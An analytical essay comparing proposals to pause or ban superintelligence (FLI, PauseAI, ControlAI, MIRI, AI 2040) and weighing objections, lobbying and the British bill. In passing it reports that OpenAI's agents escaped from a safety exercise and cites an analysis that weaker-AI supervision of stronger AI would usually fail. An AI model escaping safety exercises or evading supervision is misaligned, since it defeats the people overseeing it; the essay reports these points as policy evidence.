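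ControlAI set out its plan in *A Narrow Path*. In the first of three phases, countries would immediately adopt laws meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would set up international institutions so that rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, could not undo those laws. ControlAI has since turned the plan into draft legislation, including a British bill with no end date.

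MIRI's agreement has fifteen articles, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the first to Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Without the lower limit, a company could keep improving a large model it already owned.

| | FLI | PauseAI | ControlAI | MIRI |
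|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development of superintelligence | Training of general AI beyond GPT-4 | Development and use of superintelligence; AI research that AI largely directs | Large new training runs; research towards superintelligence |
| Threshold | Significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 10<sup>12</sup> parameters or abilities beyond GPT-4's | Able to endanger national security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for training, 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training |
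| How long | No fixed end | No fixed end | 20 years in *A Narrow Path*; no end in the British draft | Potentially decades |
| What would lift it | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public buy-in | Guaranteed safety; democratic control | Nothing stated in the British draft | Possibly years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work, controls on misuse and a globally monitored project |
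| Who must act | Governments, though the Statement names none | All UN members, by treaty; single countries can start now | National parliaments, then a coalition of countries | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Main tactics | Open letters, polls, broad coalitions | Protests and volunteers | Briefings for legislators, draft bills | A book, research papers, a draft treaty |

FLI and PauseAI both give the public a say in whether superintelligence is ever built. MIRI's conditions concern safety and how people would run the project. The Executive Council in its proposed agreement, whose first members would be the United States and China, could change the rules without consulting voters. This makes the agreement quicker to adjust, but a Brazilian or a Nigerian would have little influence over a decision that could kill them. PauseAI's treaty would include their governments as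 signatories, though Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch wrote in *Pause World* that even a treaty between the United States and China alone would be an improvement on the present.

### Stopping at superintelligence or well before it

Suppose a company wants to use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model that will write better code than any existing one but will still be far from superintelligence. FLI's Statement would allow this. PauseAI would forbid the training run unless the company could guarantee safety, and MIRI would forbid it outright. Under ControlAI's British draft, whether the run was allowed would depend partly on whether the model also became better at hacking, as a model that codes better probably would.

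MIRI sets its limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues add that a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Inspectors need to watch only the large clusters of chips before training, but afterwards they would also have to watch everyone who runs a copy. A model that can do AI research would also be harder to control once it exists, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make the limits on chips less useful.

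The case for stopping early is strong if the danger can arrive suddenly, but weaker if each generation of models is only a little more capable than the last, because governments would then have time to react. Scher and colleagues give some evidence for sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

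Scher and colleagues list many of the drawbacks of MIRI's cautious approach, including lost benefits from better AI, damage to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They would still allow new narrow systems such as self-driving cars, as would PauseAI, which exempts systems that diagnose cancer from images, for example. The groups disagree mainly about new general-purpose models, which FLI's Statement would not restrict until they approach superintelligence.

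FLI's other demands bring its position closer to MIRI's. The licences Anthony Aguirre demanded in September 2026 would let a government block the coding model before training began, and a halt to recursive self-improvement might also stop it if the company planned to use it for AI research. But a licensing office could still approve the model, which no official could do under MIRI's agreement.

### Protesters, lobbyists and coalitions

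PauseAI tries to make politicians and companies notice public opposition. In June 2025, its supporters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London offices. PauseAI also works with politicians. An MP who opened a parliamentary debate on AI that December thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare, according to Hansard (2025), the official record.

ControlAI goes to politicians first. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), described a team of fewer than 15 that began by writing to every British legislator without an introduction. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. More than 110 British legislators supported its campaign, including about half of those it had briefed. ControlAI had one staff member in Canada, and its *Campaign Statement*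 lists a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of all the party's MPs.

These are ControlAI's own figures, and legislators who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. Still, briefings seem to work better than its mass emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which directly won perhaps five to ten parliamentary supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, compared with about two briefings per supporter.

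FLI's coalition can put more pressure on a senator than a briefing can, but its unions and churches may settle for a law that deals only with jobs or children's safety. ControlAI's supporters have endorsed the narrow claim that superintelligence threatens national security, so their position is clearer.

### The British bill of 2026

ControlAI first got to test that support on 8 September, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced its bill in the House of Commons. The bill would ban superintelligence in Britain, and ControlAI drafted it with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. That summer, Ahmed (2026) had reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, was leading ControlAI's campaign. In January, another Labour peer, Lord Hunt, had asked for an international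 moratorium during a Lords debate and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power over the state, as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. A system that outperformed every scientist but could not do this would be legal, although FLI would probably count it as superintelligence. The definition suits the case Sobel made to MPs. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him calling superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

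Like the Sanders-Casar bill, the draft covers "precursors". Developers would have to take precautions against making models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. A developer who ignored the precautions could be prosecuted for recklessness. Deliberately improving one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. Companies could be fined 10% of worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, that is $5 billion plus up to about $7 million a day.

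The draft also bans automated AI research, in more precise terms than the self-improvement clause in FLI's Pro-Human Declaration. Research would be illegal if an AI system materially influenced its aims, designs or methods and no person had approved them before each important stage. For the four dangerous skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The research clause has no such wording, so a company might stay within the law if an engineer approved every stage after a glance.

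The ban would apply when a substantial part of the work happened in Britain. It could therefore cover Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, even if the chips were in America. It would not cover work done wholly abroad, and DeepMind could move its researchers abroad. Britain cannot stop superintelligence by itself, so the draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries twice a year.

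*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a treaty. That is a notable number for such a drastic measure, but fewer than the 110 who had agreed that superintelligence threatens national security. Some of the 110 may not have seen the letter, and others may have been more comfortable with the warning than with the bill's life sentences.

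The UK government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI but was open to narrower measures on national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. On 19 November, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

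Burnham has moved some way towards the campaigners' view of the danger. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and he wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Such an agreement would be closer to FLI's demand for human control than to ControlAI's bill, which would criminalise the research itself.

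### Delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different answer, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay "gives society more time to prepare" (*First look*, 2026).

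Under this plan, AI development would slow but continue. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the two countries would ban runaway self-improvement, check each other's compliance and spend about a decade on alignment and on spreading power more widely. The slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year" and leave only 8% of Americans in paid work. MIRI would prohibit AI of that kind while its agreement lasted. FLI's Statement might permit it if it fell short of superintelligence, but the unions in FLI's coalition would be unlikely to welcome it.

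The plan can also tolerate more cheating than MIRI's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, writes that each government could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at sites it could audit. If China had two million advanced chips, it could hide 30,000. If each ran at half its capacity of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, together they could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, MIRI's limit, in under a day. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take about two years. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would probably fall behind legal projects that kept advancing, but it could take the lead if they had all stopped.

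A target date is easier to negotiate than a ban with conditions, because each government knows roughly what it is giving up and for how long. But if 2040 approached and nobody could yet control a superintelligence, governments that had promised their companies and voters an end to the delay would be under pressure to go ahead. FLI's conditions avoid this, since the ban would continue until scientists and the public were satisfied. However, a country that doubted that would ever happen might refuse to join, or might leave.

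People also disagree about what would happen after a long halt. Some prefer gradual development because they fear that a 30-year pause would end in a sudden rush, with better chips and algorithms ready to use. A commenter on *New report*, a LessWrong post about MIRI's agreement, replied that anyone able to choose a gradual pace now could also choose it after a halt. That is right if the same institutions are still in charge in 30 years. The commenter accepted that circumstances could change in the meantime, which is a better argument against waiting than the fear of a sudden rush.

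### Cooperation and criticism

The groups cooperate a good deal. FLI's first grants programme, in 2015, gave MIRI $250,000 for work on aligning superintelligence, long before either organisation wanted a ban. FLI interviewed Miotti about *A Narrow Path* in the podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre testified at the Canadian Parliament's hearings on AI risk, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Miotti, who credits ControlAI's work with bringing the hearings about. Kokotajlo commented on a draft of MIRI's agreement, though he did not necessarily endorse it.

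People who want a stricter halt also sign FLI's milder texts, as Nate Soares of MIRI did in October 2025. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, cited a wish to prevent superintelligence "outright" as the reason for signing FLI's Statement, although the Statement would allow superintelligence under certain conditions. Such signatories evidently regard it as a minimum.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign FLI's 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, and stricter groups have since made the same complaint, mostly indirectly. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*, which explains its campaign among legislators, criticizes existing plans in general for addressing "only parts of the problem", and doing so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". The first criticism applies to FLI's Statement, which has no means of enforcement. The others apply less well, because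 FLI publishes its demands and made public support a condition for lifting the ban, although it kept the guest list for New Orleans secret.

Scher and colleagues raise a more serious objection, though they don't direct it at FLI. They count Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* among the proposals to prevent superintelligence, but they reject tight regulation and licensing as a substitute for a halt. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". This matters for FLI because its September demands rely on licences, which are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Aguirre would answer that a company must guarantee control before it gets a licence, so an honest regulator would refuse every dangerous application. MIRI's objection therefore applies mainly to regulators who are mistaken or under pressure from a government that wants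 to win a race.

MIRI also accepts that governments will not adopt its full agreement soon. Scher and colleagues propose to reach it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. FLI's demands for licences and limits on self-improvement could serve as some of the later stages. But a government that adopted them could also stop there, if it decided that a licensing office had dealt with the problem.

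## Objections to asking for a prohibition

Someone can believe that governments can enforce a ban on superintelligence and still think FLI is wrong to ask for one. Some objections apply to any ban, because they concern what people lose by waiting or how much power it takes to make companies wait. Others apply only to a ban with gaps that better drafting could close.

### Power over computing

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, fears tyranny more than losing the AI race to China. When the podcast host Liron Shapira asked for his nightmare scenario in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Ball described a state in which a few people control a powerful tool of violence, a middle class lives off its legal protections, and a large underclass has little say. He thinks many forms of regulation, including licensing, make this more likely, which is part of why he distrusts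 a ban that lets only one approved group build superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this kind of worry in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They also argue that a ban would not need to be very invasive today, because building a leading AI system takes a huge number of specialised chips. This is a good answer for now, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve and inspectors have to watch ever smaller groups of chips.

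Mowshowitz objected that Ball and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had presented only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or giving a global organisation unchecked power, when he thought there were others. One reader of a LessWrong post by Tegmark listed cases of restraint that needed no new law, such as the biologists' 1975 moratorium and the guidelines that keep spacecraft from contaminating other planets. But nobody had a large financial incentive to contaminate other planets, as companies do to develop AI, and FLI had already called for a voluntary pause in 2023 without success.

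Ball also expects other groups to use a regulator's power for their own ends. He imagines a GPT-7 that is better than any person at law and programming but threatens nobody. If union representatives helped decide whether to approve it, they might reject it to save jobs. This worry has looked more reasonable since unions joined FLI's coalition in 2026. Tegmark agreed that signatories of the October 2025 Statement had many motives. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the American government. A regulator with only that task could not reject a model over jobs, but one enforcing all 33 principles of the Pro-Human Declaration would have many more reasons to reject it.

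Tegmark's main example of why products need approval before release was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He said it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact, the American regulator, the FDA, refused to approve it, and nearly all of the roughly 10,000 affected babies were born in other countries. This supports his argument better than his own version does. Ball replied that the FDA has drawbacks too. It tests drugs for their average effect on large groups, which works badly for treatments tailored to one patient's cancer, and so many people now depend on the system that it is hard to change. An AI regulator could get stuck with outdated ideas in the same way, and much sooner.

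Any effective ban needs some power to inspect and punish. The wording of the law can limit what officials may consider and where they may look, but it cannot remove the risk that a government will abuse this power.

### Deaths during the delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about AI, makes the most careful argument for hurrying in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

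His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it kills everyone with probability *x*. People gain on average if 1,400(1 − *x*) exceeds 40, so a launch is worth it for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%, because 60(1 − *x*) would have to exceed 40.

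That calculation compares launching now with never launching, but FLI wants people to wait until a launch is safe. Bostrom also models waiting and usually finds that the best delay is a few months to several years. Longer delays make sense when the risk starts very high and safety research lowers it slowly but steadily.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of a world population of eight billion. If launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, the average person has an 80% chance of surviving. After a year's wait, the risk must be below about 19.4% for the average person to have a better chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. By this rough calculation, a year of research that lowers the risk by one percentage point would justify the delay. Bostrom's objection is therefore strong if safety research stalls during a ban, but much weaker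 if it progresses.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. He complained that Bostrom counted only people alive today, although Bostrom had made his name partly by arguing for the importance of future generations. He also doubted that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He objected that Bostrom never mentioned consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should want superintelligence sooner than the young do, but Häggström, who is 58, mainly hopes that AI doesn't kill him before he is 65. Bostrom had left future generations for later work and warned that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

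Häggström's demand for consent is close to FLI's condition that a ban stay in force until there is strong public support for lifting it. Under that condition, if scientists solved the safety problem and voters still refused, people would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence could cure, and the ban would not make anyone safer.

Tegmark answers that controllable AI tools can save many of these lives in the meantime. He expects self-driving cars to prevent over a million road deaths a year, and would prefer a safe superintelligence in 20 years to an unsafe one in three. At today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in those 20 years. Preventing every road death would save perhaps 2% of them. Medical tools could save many more. But Bostrom's largest gains come from stopping ageing, which no existing tool can do, so a ban would still delay them.

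People who accept a delay also disagree about when it should come. Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most by testing the finished system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which presents a mathematical model, supports an earlier pause. In the model's main scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, enough to raise a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 56%. If the developers also moved their research computers to safety work, the chance would rise to about 65%. The benefit shrinks as development continues, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good, because by then the existing model is dangerous to keep running and little later risk remains to prevent.

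The two papers mostly disagree about how much safety research improves when stronger models can help with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* accepts that a large enough improvement would favour a later pause, as Bostrom argues. Nobody has measured that improvement well enough to settle the question.

### Chips and methods that accumulate

Bostrom also warns that a pause may only delay progress, which would then come all at once. Suppose a government bans large training runs for three years. Meanwhile, the supply of chips doubles every year and better algorithms make each chip 2.5 times as useful. Together these multiply developers' effective computing power by five each year, or by 125 over the ban. A project that would have taken 125 days at the start would take one day at the end. Society would also have had no practice living with the intermediate systems that would have been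 built without the ban.

The strength of this objection depends on what the ban covers. FLI's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in training while chip-making and most research continued, though six months is too short for many chips or research advances to accumulate. MIRI's draft agreement would also monitor chips and restrict research. If the number of chips stayed the same and algorithms improved by only 20% a year, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 1.7 in three years instead of 125.

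The October 2025 Statement does not restrict chips or algorithms, but it also lets companies keep building AI short of superintelligence. People would therefore keep getting used to stronger systems, and the jump in capabilities when the ban ended would be smaller. However, companies would also get closer to superintelligence while the ban was in force. METR found in 2026 that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the last step could be very quick. This should matter less if governments lift the ban on FLI's terms, because scientists would by then agree on how to take that step safely. The greater danger is that the ban collapses early, for example because a major country leaves.

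### Developers who would not stop

If only careful developers obey a ban, careless ones may build superintelligence first. This objection is usually about China, but Bostrom lists other ways a ban could backfire. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous companies. If the ban exempted national security, work might move into the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the Statement partly for this reason. He thinks AI will go well only if developers are open about their work, and he expects a prohibition to push companies or countries into secrecy.

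*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone and finds that its closest follower would overtake it after about 12 months. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the model assumes that the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. MIRI's researchers estimate about six months for an American pause. On either estimate, a country that stopped alone would soon have to choose between starting again and losing its lead.

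FLI can answer that it has never wanted careful developers to stop while others continue. In its 2023 letter, it asked for a pause that included all key actors, and the Statement makes no exception for any country or army. The objection is therefore strongest against a ban in one country, such as the one Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed for the United States.

As Bostrom points out, strict enforcement of a worldwide ban might slowly lead to a totalitarian system, while weak enforcement would leave AI to the countries that refuse to join and to secret projects in those that did. Lawmakers can choose how strict to make enforcement, but better drafting will not remove the tradeoff between these risks.

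### A speculative danger

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, thinks talk of extinction helps AI companies. Critics of the 2023 pause letter said much the same, but the institute explained in 2025 how it might happen. It argued that such warnings make AI products sound extraordinarily powerful, which attracts customers and investors. They also encourage the belief that America must keep this power from China, and they reduce the debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower. As evidence that AGI was not close, the institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

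That survey now looks dated. In its report on Anthropic, METR found a rapid acceleration in 2026, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise that summer. Both make it harder to call the loss of control pure speculation, though neither shows that AI will cause human extinction.

Ball accepted that AI could do serious harm, but said nobody had explained persuasively how it would kill everyone. He added that people shown today's AI five years earlier would have expected it to ruin elections and put every software engineer out of work. Tegmark answered that he and three students had analyzed the most popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. He said they had calculated that the plan would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That is a good reason to distrust the plan, but it is not the probability of a catastrophe,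 because developers might find a better plan or never build superintelligence.

The Pro-Human Declaration has largely answered the complaint about present harms. The charge that a ban would help large companies is hard to believe, since it would stop the largest ones from building superintelligence. Tegmark says he personally offered the Statement to the head of every leading American AI company, and none signed.

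The charge that FLI's proposals favour rich companies over small competitors applies better to the licences it demanded in September 2026 than to its ban. A rich company can afford the audits and lawyers that licensing requires, but a small competitor cannot.

### Tegmark's two camps

Some of the sharpest disagreement came from people who share FLI's fears. Within days of launching the Statement, Tegmark divided them into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). People in Camp A consider superintelligence inevitable and want to "race to superintelligence safely", with their own company or country building it first. People in Camp B do not want anyone to race. Tegmark wrote that both groups had signed the 2023 warning about extinction, and that the new Statement "conveniently separates" them. He associated Camp A with self-regulation and Camp B with binding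 safety standards like those for medicines.

Many readers disliked the title. A commenter called Raemon accepted that the disagreement was real, but thought that asking people to pick a side would turn it into a feud. He and others preferred to ask people what they believed. Another reader warned of what had happened with climate change, where Americans had come to treat the science as a matter of political identity. A member of PauseAI, which is firmly in Camp B, could imagine judging the trade-offs differently and working at Anthropic, and did not want to be in a separate camp from people who had made that choice.

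Others said the division was false because they belonged to neither camp. One of them wanted governments to try hard for a global agreement, researchers to prepare for a race in case that failed, and responsible companies not to stop alone in the meantime. A critic called this third group "fake" and said nearly everyone who claimed to be in it was really helping the race. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had funded both technical safety research and work on international agreements.

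Another reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, argued that the two strategies do not conflict. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence as safe as possible if the race continues. The writer favoured Plan 1 and thought people working on Plan 2 should support it, partly because Plan 1 received far less money. Some commenters said those people might decline because a long pause could become unstable, its bureaucracy could block useful technology, and governments might refuse to act until someone had built a system frightening enough to persuade them.

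Tegmark's defenders also had a strong point. One wrote that the old alliance had lumped together people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who wanted to build it. This division fits companies better than individuals, because a donor can fund both plans but a company cannot both build superintelligence and refrain from building it. Even for companies, Tegmark's link between racing and self-regulation is too simple, because Anthropic, which is in the race, has given money to a group that wants stricter rules.

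Not everyone who refused to sign belonged in Camp A. One commenter had signed the 2023 warning and would have signed the Statement if safety had been its only condition. He objected to also requiring public support, because the public had once opposed smallpox vaccines, seat belts and unleaded petrol. Tegmark also reported that someone at a leading company would have signed if not for his career. He invited such people to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. Barak said no one at OpenAI would suffer for signing, but a former employee replied that nobody could guarantee that for the future.

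### Organised opposition

FLI faces political opposition from the White House. Krishnan called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter in October 2025, and President Trump rejected international control of AI in September 2026. Officials may object more to the proposed ban than to the fear behind it. According to Tegmark, even David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thinks losing control of the Earth to machines would be dystopian.

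The industry's political money goes mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Stan reported that super PACs with backers from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI laws and punish the legislators who proposed them (*What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026). A rival network with money from Anthropic wants stronger rules. Neither side has made a ban on superintelligence its aim.

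| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Aim | Light regulation; one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic's Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit, but not for use in elections |
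| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Most of the figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and those for Amodei and Anthropic come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores alone. Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for regulation.

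Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that they put only 5% of their direct spending into close general-election races, and linked this to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

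Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That overstates its side's success, since most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. The results show that AI money could not easily buy elections in 2026, but not that voters want a ban. FLI's advertising budget was at most $8 million, less than a tenth of what Leading the Future started with.

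### Credibility

Demanding a ban may make it harder to win smaller rules, as Mowshowitz's regret about the 2023 pause letter suggests. Bostrom describes several ways a call for a pause could backfire. If governments pause too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse a later one when they need it. If governments ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning too. A campaign for a pause could also lead companies and officials to join forces to play down the risks.

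The history of Leading the Future suggests that modest demands provoke opposition too. It began two months before FLI called for a ban on superintelligence, and it spent the most opposing the co-author of a state safety law that does not ban superintelligence. The 2023 letter may have hardened the industry's attitude earlier, but a campaign that had asked only for safety rules would still have faced well-funded opponents in 2026. The British government refused to support a ban that year but remained open to narrower measures on national security. This fits the idea that a large demand makes smaller ones look reasonable, though the government might have considered the narrower measures anyway. Bostrom accepts that calls for a pause can help in a similar way, by making people more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

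The Statement also won over people whom earlier letters had not. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* reports that its writer, who had declined to support previous calls for a pause, signed the Statement with his partner. A former British defence secretary, writing for RUSI, compared the threat to nuclear war and called for a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* noted that critics used to dismiss these fears for lack of scientific and public support, and that such a broad list of signatories makes this harder.

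Better drafting can do little about this problem because, unlike those with chips or military exemptions, it concerns the act of asking for a prohibition. FLI can still limit the damage by being careful with dates. If superintelligence has not arrived by late 2027, opponents will quote Anthony Aguirre's October 2025 warning that it might be only one to two years away, even though the Statement gives no date and would still be just as relevant.

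## Why the demands hardened

FLI wanted cooperation in 2017, a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025. Its leaders have given several reasons for the change, and its history suggests a few more. Some of these can't explain the change because they came after it.

### Seven documents side by side

| Document | Addressed to | Demand | Binding? | Until when | Signed or issued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Mainly AI researchers and developers | Cooperate on safety; build superintelligence only for widely shared ideals | No | No end stated | 5,720 people, including heads of AI laboratories |
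| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories, then governments | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Voluntary at first, then a moratorium | At least six months | 31,810 people, including Musk and Bengio |
| Licensing letter, October 2023 | Eight members of Congress | Require licences to deploy advanced models | Yes, once law | No end stated | FLI and Encode Justice |
| White House submission, March 2025 | Trump administration | Moratorium on systems that could escape human control; off-switches | Yes, if adopted | No end stated | FLI |
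| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No one named; in effect, governments | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Yes, if adopted | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | 134,015 people, including Hinton, Bannon and Prince Harry |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | No one named; in effect, governments and companies | The same ban, plus 32 other principles | Mostly, if adopted | The same two conditions for superintelligence | 908 people and 313 organisations |
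| UN week demands, September 2026 | Every country | Licences, criminal liability, a halt to recursive self-improvement, exclusion from markets | Yes, if adopted | No end stated | FLI |

By March 2023, FLI was asking laboratories to stop some of their work for a stated minimum period, with governments to step in if they did not. By October it was writing to legislators, and its main demands since then have needed the force of law. In 2025 it changed its position on how long a halt should last, making the end of a ban depend on scientists and the public. The signatories changed most in 2026, when unions and churches joined.

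FLI's demands hardened unevenly. FLI had asked laboratories to stop training, but the licensing letter seven months later covered only deployment. The list from September 2026 leaves out the ban on superintelligence.

FLI never asked anyone to stop all AI development, and in September 2026 Aguirre still wanted "controllable AI tools" to drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. All seven documents also include human control in some form, though it went from an aspiration in 2017 to a condition for building superintelligence by 2025.

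### Shorter forecasts

FLI hardened its demands in 2023 as people began to expect AGI sooner, which fits its leaders' explanation that forecasts drove the demands. Anthony Aguirre told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) that when he and Max Tegmark began, AGI was "clearly decades away" and the subject was "pleasantly abstract". Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that three years earlier most experts had expected to wait decades for AI that could master language well enough to fool a person, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". FLI dated its pause letter about a week after GPT-4 came out.

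This explanation works less well for 2025. In September 2023 Tegmark cited a forecast of AGI in 2026, with superintelligence within a year of it. In *The Hopium Wars*, 13 months later, he cited 2027 for "weak AGI". In March 2025 Aguirre wrote in *Keep the Future Human* that forecasters with good records gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and 50% within two to five. These forecasts used different definitions of AGI, so the comparison is rough, but each put AGI a few years away. The large drop in expected time to AGI, from decades to years, happened before FLI demanded a ban. FLI also sent Congress its fairly mild licensing letter only a month after Tegmark cited the 2026 forecast.

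Aguirre co-founded Metaculus, the forecasting website that produced several of these numbers, partly to help FLI plan. He told Filan that it had been of "surprisingly little" use for this, because a change from 70% to 80% almost never alters a decision. He thought the difference between forecasts of AGI in 2030 and in 2035 did matter to people in AI safety. Judging by his account, small changes in the forecasts after 2023 are unlikely to have changed FLI's policy.

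### The failure of voluntary restraint

FLI asked companies to cooperate, then to pause, and turned to the law when they did neither. This order is consistent with disappointment in the companies, and Tegmark has given part of that explanation. Six months after the pause letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were in a "race to the bottom". He also wanted more powerful models paused "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards" (The Decoder, *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*). This demand, made two years before the Statement, tied the end of the pause to a condition instead of a date.

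But FLI turned to governments too early for disappointment to be the whole reason. The pause letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act, and FLI published its paper for policymakers only three weeks into the six months that the letter had proposed for a pause. Tegmark says he never expected an immediate pause, though his word is the only direct evidence for that. If his account is accurate, the companies' refusal confirmed what he already believed.

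Disappointment better explains the later tone. Aguirre told Filan that FLI could once put the heads of several laboratories in a room and "have them smiling and agreeing with each other", but that they were now "bitter rivals". By September 2026 he had said publicly that he no longer trusted the companies to regulate themselves.

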